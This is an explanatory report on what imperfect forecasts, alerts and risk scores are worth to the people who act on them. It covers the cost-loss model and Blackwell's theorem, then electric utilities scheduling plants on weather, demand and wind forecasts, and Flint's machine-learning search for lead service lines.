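# What imperfect predictions and monitoring tools are worth to the people who act on them

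## How a signal that is often wrong can still save money

In the study of decisions, a signal is any forecast, risk score, alert or flag that a person receives before deciding what to do. Electric utilities schedule power plants using forecasts of demand, truck fleets get alerts about engines that may soon fail, and software companies run tools that flag suspect code. Organisations pay for these signals even though almost all of them are wrong some of the time and many are wrong most of the times they go off. Whether a signal is worth paying for depends on how common the problem is, how often the signal misses it or raises a false alarm, and what each kind of error costs. Economists and decision theorists study this question as the value of information.

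The value of a signal is how much it reduces expected cost, the average cost over a long run of similar cases, before subtracting the price of the signal itself. The textbook calculation assumes a user who knows how reliable the signal is and always picks the response with the lowest expected cost. Real users often get less value from the same signal, and sometimes they would have done better without it.

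### The rates that describe a signal

Suppose a signal flags some cases and not others, and each case either has a problem or is sound. The base rate is the share of all cases that have a problem. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real problems that the signal flags. A miss is a real problem that it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the signal flags. The hit rate, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real problems.

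The detection rate and the hit rate are easy to mix up because both count the problems the signal caught. The detection rate divides that count by the total number of problems, and the hit rate divides it by the total number of flags. Weather forecasters, however, use "hit rate" to mean the detection rate. The hit rate also tends to be lower when a problem is rare, because there are few real cases to catch and many sound ones to flag by mistake.

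Many signals come as a score, and the user chooses how high a score must be to count as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more problems but sets off more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes how well a score performs across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random real problem scores higher than a random sound case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't take into account the base rate or the cost of an error.

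### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century, to work out when a forecast is worth acting on. A user faces a possible event, such as ice on a road. Taking precautions costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents the loss L that the event would otherwise cause. If the probability of the event is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, while acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever q is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

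Acting on an alarm saves money on average only if the hit rate, the probability that an alarm signals a real problem, exceeds C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, acting on every alarm saves money even when almost nine in ten are false. The same comparison, with the costs of review added, gives the break-even point for a tool that checks an AI system's work.

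Cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson collected estimates of 0.03 for growers drying raisins in the open, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model of that name, gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather. At a ratio of 0.03, a raisin grower saves money on average by acting on a rain warning that comes true only one time in twenty.

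The model is deliberately crude. It measures every consequence in money and assumes that the user cares only about the long-run average, not the occasional disaster. If precautions prevent only part of the damage, L must represent just that part.

### A worked example

In an example with 1,000 cases and a base rate of 5%, 50 cases have a problem. An unattended problem costs 100, and a precaution costs 10. The signal has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it flags 35 of the 50 problems and 95 of the 950 sound cases. That makes 130 alarms, 73% of which are false.

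A user who never acts pays for 50 problems at 100 each, or 5.0 per case. A user who acts on every alarm pays for 130 precautions at 10 each and for 15 misses at 100 each, a total of 2,800, or 2.8 per case. The signal cuts the cost by almost half even though nearly three in four alarms are false. Acting on the alarms saves money because the hit rate of 27% is well above the cost-loss ratio of 10%. A perfect signal would lead to 50 precautions and no misses, at a cost of 0.5 per case.

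If the base rate drops to 0.5% and everything else stays the same, 10,000 cases will again include 50 problems. The signal again catches 35 of them, but it also flags 995 sound cases, so only 3.4% of the alarms are real. Acting on every alarm costs 1.18 per case, more than twice the 0.5 it costs to ignore them all.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the alarm | 27% | 3.4% |
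| Cost per case, never acting | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Cost per case, always acting | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Cost per case, acting on every alarm | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| Cost per case, perfect signal | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general formula. Write s for the base rate, H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate. The expected cost per case of obeying the signal is then

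sL − s(L − C)H + (1 − s)CF.

The first term is the cost of never acting, the second is the saving from the problems caught, and the third is the money wasted on false alarms. At the 5% base rate, the saving is 3.15 per case and the waste is 0.95. At 0.5%, the saving falls to 0.315, but the waste is still about 1.0 because nearly all cases are sound at either rate.

From the formula one can find where the signal starts to pay. Stephenson's condition for beating a policy of never acting is

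H/F > [C/(L − C)] × [(1 − s)/s].

In the example, H/F is 7 and C/(L − C) is one ninth, so the base rate must be above 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. It must also be no higher than one quarter, because beyond that even the unflagged cases are risky enough to justify a precaution, and the cheapest policy is to act every time. The alarm has value to an ideal user only when the base rate is between those limits.

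Stephenson shows that as the base rate falls, the expected cost depends more on the false-alarm rate and less on the detection rate, which makes rare events difficult for warning systems. He also considers users who would accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid one terrible month. In a simulated example with an average of one bad day a month and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the average loss was lowest with a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the threshold that best limited the largest losses had a false-alarm rate of 23%. Someone who could be ruined by a single miss may therefore be right to accept many more false alarms than would minimize the average loss.

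### The price of a forecast

Thompson and Beranek (1966), in *The Efficient Use of an Imperfect Forecast*, used decision theory to price forecasts. They worked out the best strategy for someone who knows the probabilities of the various forecast errors, then expressed the expected profit in terms of the chance that the forecast is correct. The most anyone should pay for a forecast is the profit it adds. Their method can also be used to price a forecasting technique and to decide when a gain in accuracy is worth the expense.

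At the 5% base rate, the alarm in the worked example reduces the average cost per case from 5.0 to 2.8, a saving of 2.2. Perfect information would save 4.5, the most that any signal about this problem could save, so the alarm achieves 49% of the possible saving. Raising its detection rate from 70% to 80% would save a further 0.45 per case, while halving its false-alarm rate would save a further 0.475. An engineer who can afford only one of these improvements therefore has a slight reason to choose fewer false alarms, and a much stronger one at the lower base rate.

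At 0.5%, the value of the alarm is zero, because obeying it would lose 0.68 per case and an ideal user would ignore it. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) includes this in its formula for a user who cares only about averages. The value of a warning is the saving from following it or zero, whichever is larger.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result behind that floor of zero in 1951 and extended it in 1953. A signal is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it from the other just by adding noise, for instance by flipping an alarm's output at random one time in ten. By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is a garbled version of another exactly when every ideal user does at least as well with the original, whatever the decision and the stakes.

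Enough noise turns any signal into a coin toss, so having no signal is the extreme case of having a noisy one. Free information therefore never hurts an ideal user, who can always ignore the signal and changes course only when the signal, read correctly, makes the change cheaper on average. Individual decisions can still go wrong, since each false alarm wastes 10 and the gain shows up only in the average.

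That argument holds only if the signal is free, the user knows how far to trust it, and reading it doesn't interfere with anything else the user would have done.

### How information can hurt a real user

The simplest way to lose from a signal is to trust it too much. At the 0.5% base rate, someone who acts on every alarm is worse off than someone with no alarm. Whitmeyer (2023) gives another example in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*. An action gains 20 if a condition holds and loses 30 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the condition is at least 60% likely. The user starts at 50% and sees a favourable signal that should raise the estimate to 56.25%. A user who updates correctly still declines, but one who overreacts and raises the estimate to 62.5% takes the action and loses 1.875 on average.

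Underreacting to a signal does less harm than overreacting. Whitmeyer describes earlier proofs that people whose beliefs move in the right direction, but not far enough, never end up worse off on average than with no information. They can, however, do worse with a more detailed signal than with a simpler one. Suppose someone facing the same decision shifts their beliefs only half as far as the evidence warrants. A simple signal that either rules out the condition or makes it 75% likely earns this person 5 on average. A more detailed signal, which splits the 75% cases into 62.5% and 87.5%, earns 4.58, because the person now hesitates at 62.5%. People who overreact have no such protection, and Whitmeyer notes that one can always construct a decision in which their losses are as large as one likes.

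Ignoring a signal gives up whatever it could have saved, which is 2.2 per case at the 5% base rate, along with any money already spent on it. Ugarov and colleagues give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The crew had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night, and this may have added to the deaths. People also abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms make fewer mistakes than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

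People also misjudge how much a signal is worth. Ugarov and colleagues paid 207 laboratory subjects to make protection decisions in which $5 would insure against a $20 loss. The subjects knew the base rate and the error rates of each warning, and stated the most they would pay to receive it. They offered too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. They lowered their offers too little for false alarms when the loss was unlikely, and too little for misses when it was likely. Attitudes to risk and weak probability skills explained only part of this. The pattern best fitted a rule of thumb that treats the two kinds of error the same. That rule would be costly in the worked example, where an extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate costs about twice as much as an extra point on the miss rate. The stakes in the laboratory were small, and a business that sees its losses every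 month might learn to do better.

Because checking takes effort, advice can make decisions worse even when the user makes no mistake. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a decision maker who gets AI advice and then chooses how much further checking to do, such as a doctor who sees a risk score before deciding whether to order tests. They measure the quality of the final decision and leave out the effort of checking, because the decision maker usually bears it privately. In their treatment example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill or in a state where treatment does harm. Without advice, the doctor runs tests. Advice can make her sure enough to skip them, and the average decision gets worse because the tests would have improved it more than the advice does. With four or more possible conditions, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that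 matter most.

Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states and people reason correctly from the advice. The two-state case includes any alarm for a single problem that is either present or absent. Where harm is possible, they find that decision quality can fall at first as the advice becomes more informative and then recover, so a mediocre tool can do damage that a good one would not. The doctor may well be better off in either case because she does less work, but her patients bear the harm from the skipped tests.

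Researchers distinguish the value of a signal from the results people get with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value by the best possible use of the signal and treats misreading, overweighting and underweighting separately. In a statistics blog post about a paper with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, Jessica Hullman divides the shortfall from the best possible result into four parts. A person may start from the wrong base rate, fail to extract the information in the signal, combine that information with the base rate incorrectly, or hold the right belief and still choose the wrong action.

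In an experiment with videos of people's faces, people who could see AI predictions improved their decisions but still did not use more than half of the information the AI offered. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that the AI predictions held about 65% of all the useful information available, unaided human decisions held about 15%, and human decisions made with the AI predictions held about 30%. Such results need careful interpretation, because participants are not always told enough to do well. Hullman and her co-authors examined 35 studies that claimed to find biased use of AI advice and similar displays, and only 6 had given participants enough information for even an ideal user to find the right answer.

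### Accuracy and decision value

At the 5% base rate, the alarm in the worked example is right in 89% of cases and saves 2.2 per case. A rule that never raises an alarm is right in 95% of cases but saves nothing. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) cites forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality and little value. It also points to fog at airports, where a miss is so expensive that forecasters may be right to warn too often on purpose.

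Better measures of accuracy do not remove the difficulty. In the same example, a stricter alarm with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1% is right in 96% of cases. Neither alarm is a garbled version of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them, and which one is worth more depends on the costs. When a precaution costs 10, the original alarm lowers the cost per case to 2.8 and the strict one only to 3.3. When a precaution costs 30, the original alarm is useless because its 27% hit rate is below the cost-loss ratio, but the strict alarm still lowers the cost per case from 5.0 to 3.9. The AUC is 0.80 for the original alarm and about 0.70 for the strict one at either precaution cost.

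Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts of heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2%. The forecasts scored 0.06 on a standard measure that corresponds to the average value for users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. They scored 0.65 on another measure, which is derived from the AUC and is close to the value for the best-placed user. Relative to perfect information, a signal is worth most to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. That user gets a share of the saving from perfect information equal to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which would be 60% in the worked example.

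A probability forecast is useful to more people than a plain yes or no because each user can act when the probability passes their own cost-loss ratio. Forecasters get these probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of extreme weather one day ahead had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The single forecast would not have helped a raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03. These figures are potential values, and CAWCR notes that users have to set their thresholds from past performance and will get less value if conditions change or the record is too short.

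Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether forecasts with better standard accuracy scores lead to cheaper decisions. They compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, on European weather in 2021. For each forecast, they calculated what an ideal user would do and what that action would have cost given the weather that followed. The two systems had similar accuracy scores for temperature 15 days ahead, but the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for a farmer protecting hardy crops from severe frost and up to 11% higher for one protecting crops that suffer in mild cold.

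Raeth and Ludwig saw a smaller effect in the sale of wind power, where a producer must promise a quantity in advance and pay for any shortfall. One day ahead, the machine-learning model produced slightly lower costs even though the physics-based system had the better accuracy score. They suggest that accuracy and cost are more closely related in this task because errors matter about equally at all wind speeds. A frost decision, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the forecast's accuracy within a few degrees of the temperature that kills the plant.

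*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reached a similar result for European cities, using other models and allowing for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. In some southern cities, a physics-based model that caught more events was better when protection was cheap, but an AI model with fewer false alarms was better when protection was expensive.

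The percentages in Raeth and Ludwig's comparison are the largest differences they found. The comparison used a single year of weather, and no farmer or power company took part. The cost figures are their own assumptions. They looked for weather-dependent decisions whose costs someone had already set out as a formula but found none, perhaps because companies and governments prefer to keep such numbers private.

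## Electric utilities: scheduling power plants on imperfect forecasts

Raeth and Ludwig found no weather-dependent decision with a ready-made cost formula, but the scheduling of power plants comes close to having one. Utilities can store only a small part of the electricity they sell, so they generate most of it as customers use it. Engineers choose which plants to run by solving an optimisation problem that includes the cost of every start and every unit of fuel. Researchers can solve that problem once with a poor forecast and again with a better one, then compare the costs. Most estimates of what forecasts are worth to utilities come from such simulations, which assume that the operator always follows the cheapest schedule the computer finds.

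### How a forecast decides which plants run

The main decision, which engineers call unit commitment, is which power plants to run the next day. The operator forecasts demand for every hour, subtracts the wind and solar power it expects, and picks enough plants to cover the remainder plus a reserve. It chooses a day ahead because some large plants need many hours' notice. Those plants produce cheap electricity at a steady rate, while plants that can start within minutes burn more fuel per unit of electricity. On the day itself, the operator covers any shortage with quick-start plants or spot-market purchases, and turns plants down if there is a surplus.

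Much of the uncertainty about tomorrow's demand comes from the temperature. Davison, Gurtuna and colleagues (2012), in *Factors affecting the value of environmental predictions to the energy sector*, plotted demand in Ontario against the temperature in Toronto and found that demand rose as cold days got colder and hot days got hotter. Daylight and public holidays also affect demand, but operators know those in advance. Altalo and Smith (2004), in *Using ensemble weather forecasts to manage utilities risk*, attribute 40% to 90% of the error in demand forecasts to the weather forecast, and say this part of the error can reach 8% to 10% of demand.

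*The Estimated Impact of Weather on Daily* gives figures for Duke Power, a US utility. At the height of summer or winter, a five-degree temperature error can shift demand by 600 to 1,000 MW, the output of one or two midsize coal units. Running 500 MW of coal costs about $250,000 a day, and getting the same output from combustion turbines can cost up to $500,000. If a forecast that is too mild forces the utility to run 500 MW of turbines for a day instead of a coal unit it could have started, the error costs up to $250,000.

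When a demand forecast is too high, the utility pays to start plants it doesn't need, which then run below their most efficient output. By a conservative estimate, weather forecast errors cost Duke Power $8 million a year in plant start-ups and shutdowns.

Forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high rarely cost the same. *Decision-Focused Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a demand forecast that is 3% too low costs more than one that is 5% too high, because an operator with too few plants running may have to cut customers off. With wind, a forecast that is too high leaves the operator short of plants, while one that is too low leaves a surplus and may force the operator to switch off wind turbines.

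### Savings from demand and temperature forecasts

Hobbs, Jitprapaikulsarn and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts*, simulated several power systems to find out what better demand forecasts would save. They generated artificial forecasts with the same pattern of errors that users of a neural-network forecasting system had seen. For each forecast, they found the cheapest set of plants, then calculated the cost of meeting the actual demand.

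They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a percentage of demand. When that error was between 3% and 5%, cutting it by one percentage point lowered variable generation costs, which are mostly fuel, by about 0.1% to 0.3%. For a utility with 10,000 MW, they estimated the saving at up to $1.6 million a year, which they called conservative. A survey of 19 utilities gave broadly similar values, but these were also estimates, made with simpler methods, so they don't show that any utility actually saved the money.

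Many operators may also have smaller forecast errors than those Hobbs and colleagues studied. In *The Value of Wind Power Forecasting*, Lew, Milligan and colleagues (2011) report that day-ahead demand forecasts are typically off by only 1% to 3%.

In *The Value of National Weather Service Forecasts in Scheduling Electricity Generation*, Weiher, Teisberg and Khotanzad estimated how much US generators save by using existing weather forecasts. At six sites around the country, they compared four forecasts of the next day's weather. The crudest was that the weather would not change. The second was a computer forecast from the National Weather Service, and the third was the agency's official forecast, which includes the improvements its forecasters typically make. The fourth was a perfect forecast, which the researchers could construct because the weather had already happened. They turned each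 one into a demand forecast and calculated the cost of meeting demand with the resulting schedule.

The official forecasts saved $155 million a year, apparently compared with assuming that the weather would stay the same. Perfect forecasts would have saved another $69 million, so the official ones achieved about 69% of the possible saving, compared with 49% for the alarm in the worked example.

Tudor Rose's overview of the value of weather services describes the models used in this research. One model chose the plants in advance from a demand forecast, and another adjusted the schedule on the day to make up for the forecast's error. A further step linked the accuracy of the temperature forecast to the accuracy of the demand forecast. The published version, which Davison and colleagues cite as Teisberg and co-authors (2005), gives a slightly higher saving of $166 million a year, or about $450,000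 a day for the whole country. Tudor Rose describes this as the saving relative to having no temperature forecasts. Davison and colleagues point out that the annual total is large because utilities make the same small gain every day.

### Savings from wind and solar forecasts

Wind is much harder to forecast than demand. Lew and colleagues put the average day-ahead error at 15% to 20% for a single wind plant. Over much of a turbine's range, its power rises with the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast that overstates the wind speed by 10% overstates the power by about 33%. Errors partly cancel across many plants, but the researchers still found errors of 12% to 16% for all the plants in a state combined.

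Lew and colleagues simulated the grid of the western United States hour by hour, using weather from 2004 to 2006. They reduced the wind forecast error by 10%, 20% and 100% in every hour and recalculated the cost of running the system. They also varied how much of the region's electricity came from wind.

| Simulated result per year | Existing forecast | Errors 10% smaller | Errors 20% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
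| Saving with 14% wind | – | $28 million | $52 million |
| Saving with 24% wind | – | $100 million | $195 million |
| Shortfall in reserves with 24% wind | 43 GWh | 24 GWh | 15 GWh |
| Wind power left unused with 24% wind | 655 GWh | 628 GWh | 613 GWh |

Raising wind's share from 14% to 24% more than tripled the value of a 10% improvement in wind forecasts. At 24%, the forecast was off by nearly half of installed wind capacity in some hours. Below 14%, better forecasts made no significant difference to reserves or unused wind, because the region had enough quick-start plants to cover the errors.

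The region used 714 million MWh in 2009, so savings of $28 million come to only about four cents per MWh. Lew and colleagues multiplied the western results by five for a rough national estimate of $140 million a year, given a 10% improvement and 14% wind. This assumes other regions operate much as the West does.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *The Value of Improved Wind Power Forecasting* that the value of a better forecast depended heavily on which power plants the grid had. They gave the same small test grid three mixes of plants, modelled on those of California, New England and the Midwest, and left everything else unchanged. They then ran 480 simulations, each covering a year, with different amounts of wind and different improvements in the forecast. A Midwestern grid that gets more than 60% of its power from coal can't adjust its output in the same way as a Californian one.

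Wang and colleagues also report that the average day-ahead forecast error for a 100 MW wind plant fell from 12% in 2006 to 10% in 2015, a reduction of about 17%. The error one hour ahead fell from 12% to 7%. The 10% and 20% improvements that Lew and colleagues simulated are therefore realistic, although real improvements vary from hour to hour.

Researchers at Colorado State University and the US weather agency NOAA studied a decade of improvements to NOAA's HRRR weather model. They counted the cost to utilities of expecting too much wind as well as too little, and calculated that the more accurate forecasts had saved consumers over $150 million a year.

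Estimates for solar power are smaller so far. *By the Numbers*, a round-up from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, describes a 2016 project by the National Center for Atmospheric Research and the utility Xcel Energy. The reduction in solar forecast errors was valued at $11 million, which was expected to reach $45 million by 2040 as solar capacity grew. *Economic Value of Research to Improve Solar Power Forecasting* simulates production costs under day-ahead scheduling, as most of the wind studies do.

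### Where extra accuracy stops paying

Large forecast errors cost utilities disproportionately more than small ones. An operator can cover a small shortfall with plants that are already running, but a large one requires starting expensive units. In another example by Li and colleagues, increasing the error from 2.5% to 5% adds far more cost than increasing it from zero to 2.5%.

This is why the first improvements in a forecast tend to be the most valuable. If the cost of an error rises with its square, making every error 10% smaller removes 19% of the cost, because 0.9 squared is 0.81. Cutting the errors by another 10% of their original size removes a further 17% of the original cost, and the last such cut, from a tenth of the original error to none, removes only 1%.

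In the simulations by Lew and colleagues, each further improvement in the forecast also saved less than the one before, all the way to a perfect forecast. With 14% wind, the first 10% improvement saved $28 million and the second saved $24 million. With 24% wind, the first cut the shortfall in reserves by 19 GWh and the second by 9 GWh.

Weiher and colleagues valued a 1% improvement in the official temperature forecast at $1.3 million a year. If they measured improvement on the same scale throughout, the average value of each 1% between the official forecast and a perfect one would be $0.69 million a year, about half as much.

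In their wind simulations, Lew et al. and Wang et al. improved the forecast by the same percentage in every hour, but improving every hour equally may not be the best use of a forecaster's effort. In a part of Arizona with 1,920 MW of wind capacity, Lew et al. found that the forecast error was below 500 MW for 80% of the year but reached 1,500 MW in a few hours. They suggest concentrating on the largest errors and on forecasts of too much wind, because predicting too much causes more trouble than predicting too little.

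Longer forecasts also bring limited gains. *Impact of 15-day energy forecasts on the hydro-thermal scheduling* (Rasku, Miettinen and colleagues, 2020) simulated a possible 2030 power system for the Nordic and Baltic countries, Germany and Poland. Hydroelectric reservoirs can hold water back for days or months, so their operators might benefit from long forecasts. The study compared a 36-hour forecast with longer ones of up to 348 hours, a little over two weeks. Beyond the end of each forecast, the simulated operator had only monthly averages.

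Longer forecasts cut the yearly cost of running the system by 0.20% to 0.35%, or €58 million to €99 million out of about €28 billion. The gain stopped growing once forecasts reached about 132 to 156 hours, roughly six days. Fuel and emission costs rose slightly beyond that length. Rasku and colleagues suspect that the wide range of possible weather in the later days made the simulated schedules too cautious. The simulation did keep more idle plants running, but this explained only part of the increase.

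Their result depends on the power system they chose. With the 36-hour forecast, that system already used nearly all its wind and water, so longer forecasts could prevent little waste. Most of the saving came from burning biomass instead of coal and gas, so its size depends on the assumed fuel and carbon prices. The simulation used weather from a single year, 2017, and river flows from 2012. Rasku and colleagues think that an isolated grid, or one that relies more on wind, might gain more from longer forecasts.

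A perfect forecast may not produce the cheapest schedule. Li and colleagues give the example of an operator who must buy a fixed reserve the day before, whatever the forecast. If the forecast is 3% too low, the operator buys less ordinary capacity and covers the gap with the reserve, which is already paid for. With a perfect forecast, the reserve goes unused. The low forecast is cheaper in this example, but it uses up the margin that protects customers from a blackout.

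### Schedulers who treat the forecast as exact

A utility can also save money by making better use of the forecast it already has. Alexandridis and Krzysztofowicz (1982) compared two schedulers in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology report *Value of Categorical and Probabilistic Temperature Forecasts for Scheduling of Power Generation*. One scheduler allows for error in the temperature forecast when choosing how much capacity to prepare. The other follows the more conventional practice and treats the forecast as exact, which would be the best policy only if forecasts were perfect.

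They considered both schedulers with two kinds of forecast. One gives a single temperature. The other gives a range that should contain the actual temperature with a stated probability, and the range widens when the forecaster is less certain. They based the error rates on experiments at the National Weather Service. This design let them measure the gain from a more informative forecast separately from the loss a scheduler suffers by ignoring uncertainty.

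Suppose a utility forecasts demand of 10,000 MW for one hour, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 MW. Each megawatt of surplus costs $10, and each megawatt of shortage costs $40. A scheduler who treats the forecast as exact prepares 10,000 MW and loses about $5,980 on average.

The cheapest policy is to add capacity until the chance of a shortage falls to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, which is the cost-loss rule applied to one megawatt at a time. That means preparing about 10,250 MW, which lowers the average loss to about $4,200. The second scheduler therefore loses 30% less than the first with the same forecast. The first would need a forecast with errors 30% smaller to do as well.

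In this example, making the errors 10% smaller also saves more for the scheduler who ignores uncertainty (about $600 an hour) than for the one who plans for it (about $420). The wind estimates by Lew and colleagues assume that operators count on the forecast amount of wind and keep a reserve on top. Operators might therefore get part of the saving that the study attributes to better forecasts by planning for the errors in the forecasts they already have.

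Few power companies use probability forecasts, even decades after the MIT report. Von Bremen, Schyska and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating the value of probabilistic forecasts in power systems* that meteorologists have promoted these forecasts for years, but the energy sector still makes limited use of them. *ProPower* (2024), a presentation about a tool for simulating power companies' decisions, says that the companies still rely mainly on single-value forecasts and hesitate to change how they decide.

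### Forecasts that utilities leave unused

Davison and colleagues interviewed people in the Canadian energy industry and found that they rarely made full use of the available forecasts. Power producers routinely used temperature forecasts to schedule plants. But an Alberta utility with dams on rivers fed by the Rocky Mountains had not used river-flow forecasts to manage the dams before 2007, although it was thinking about buying software to do so.

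For some decisions, the utility had little to gain. Davison and colleagues used the results of Hobbs and colleagues to estimate that better forecasts of river flow over the next two days would reduce the need for backup plants by only about $55,000 a year across Alberta. Using the same forecasts to hold water back for hours with higher prices would be worth about $750,000 a year if the forecasts were perfect. Rivers elsewhere may offer larger gains. CIRA cites a 2020 study that valued such forecasts at $0.9 million to $1.2 million a year for each of two 100 MW hydroelectric plants, each about a tenth the size of Alberta's total hydroelectric capacity.

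Seasonal forecasts seemed more valuable. Electricity in Alberta sold for about $50 per MWh in spring, when the rivers were high, and for over $100 in autumn. If a good forecast let the utilities store an extra 10% of the spring water and use it when prices were high, it would be worth about $3.6 million a year. The interviews revealed no significant use of these forecasts either.

Davison and colleagues attribute much of this to how operators handle risk. The law sets upper and lower limits on water levels, partly to protect other users of the river. An operator who followed a seasonal forecast might make more money on average but would occasionally break a limit, so the average gain doesn't justify the risk. On the Columbia River, the US Army Corps of Engineers restricts the flow out of dams based on the worst year on record, or one almost as bad. An operator who plans for the worst case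 gains nothing from a forecast that a disaster is less likely, unless the forecast rules the disaster out.

Scheduling power plants for tomorrow's temperature differs from operating a dam because the utility repeats the decision every day and a single mistake rarely leads to disaster, so it can judge a forecast by its average result. The utility also deals mainly with one uncertain quantity, while dam operators have to consider several, and a better forecast of one may not change what they do.

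Davison and colleagues suggest that regulators could let water levels pass a limit for a few minutes a day, or replace bans with fines, so that operators could act on good but imperfect forecasts. But the current limits also protect fish habitats and recreation, and the $3.6 million covers only electricity. The researchers based that figure on an assumed increase in stored water, and they acknowledge that rivers in the Rocky Mountains are hard to forecast. The interviews show that caution is one reason forecasts go unused, but they can't be used to estimate how much money that caution costs.

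### Machine learning at grid operators

Utilities were already using neural networks to forecast demand when Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 1999. Developers usually train a forecasting model to minimise its average error. In decision-focused learning, a more recent approach that Li and colleagues review, they train it to minimise the cost of the resulting schedule. The model can then learn that underestimating demand costs more than overestimating it. Training is slow because the computer has to solve a scheduling problem for every example on each pass through the data.

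ERCOT, a grid operator, manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools that its staff had built and were using. One forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large customers that can change their demand at short notice. Both update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead. They average the results of seven models, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

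ERCOT's staff use these forecasts to spot and analyse problems in the electricity market, and the review doesn't say that the forecasts determine which plants run. It lists one possible future use as warning operators when the weather makes a large error more likely in the forecast of demand minus wind and solar. The warning would give operators some of the information about uncertainty that a single-value forecast leaves out. ERCOT describes the benefits of such uses only in general terms, such as reliability and lower risk, and doesn't estimate savings.

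Adoption of machine learning has been slow for several reasons. Engineers hesitate to rely on a recommendation when they can't see how the model reached it, especially when a mistake could cause a blackout. Much of ERCOT's data is incomplete or hard to access, few of its staff have experience with machine learning, and security rules limit its use of cloud computing.

Outsiders have little chance of checking what these forecasts save in practice. *ProPower* notes that power companies are reluctant to publish their findings, and Davis and Altalo's *The Economic Value of Weather Forecast Errors* describes forecast error as a sensitive subject inside and outside utilities.

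## Water utilities: finding lead pipes in Flint

A water utility that predicts which of its pipes contain lead can check those predictions only by digging. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning model to help choose where to dig in 2016 and 2017, dropped it in 2018 and returned to it in 2019 under a court settlement. Crews have now dug at about 31,930 addresses, nearly every one in use, so anyone can compare the model's predictions with the pipes the crews found.

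In April 2014, a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money, and officials failed to treat the river water to prevent corrosion. The water corroded the service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the main under the street, and lead got into the drinking water. The city returned to Detroit's water after 18 months. In 2016 it began replacing service lines made of lead or galvanized steel, but nobody knew which homes had them.

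### Building a model from bad records

Flint's water department had records on over 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of hand-marked maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's records with inspected pipes. Of 1,489 homes listed as copper, about a quarter had lead or galvanized steel in at least one part of the line. Of 84 homes listed as lead, 24 had copper throughout.

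The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, kept the records and added the age, value and location of properties, the results of tap-water tests, and more than 3,000 inspections of the part of the line visible from inside a home. Age, value and location were the most informative. Cheaper homes and those built during or before the Second World War were more likely to have lead.

A program called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used these data to estimate the probability that each home had hazardous pipes. A second statistical step adjusted the probabilities by voting precinct, pulling the estimates for precincts with few digs towards the citywide average.

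The earliest digs in Flint were unrepresentative because officials had picked homes where they expected lead. By late September 2016, crews had found it at 165 of 171 homes. In November the researchers estimated that the city would need to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines. It has since replaced 11,600. Flint's many empty homes may explain some of the difference, but a sample of homes picked because they were expected to have lead will also exaggerate how common lead is.

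To get a fairer sample, the researchers asked for cheap test digs. A hydrovac truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it away, exposing both parts of the line for as little as $250. The trucks can't dig through pavement, and 20% to 25% of attempts failed. The researchers chose some homes to represent the whole city and others because they were of particular interest. They proposed a full procedure in which most test digs go to homes where the result would improve the model most, while replacement crews go to the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes.

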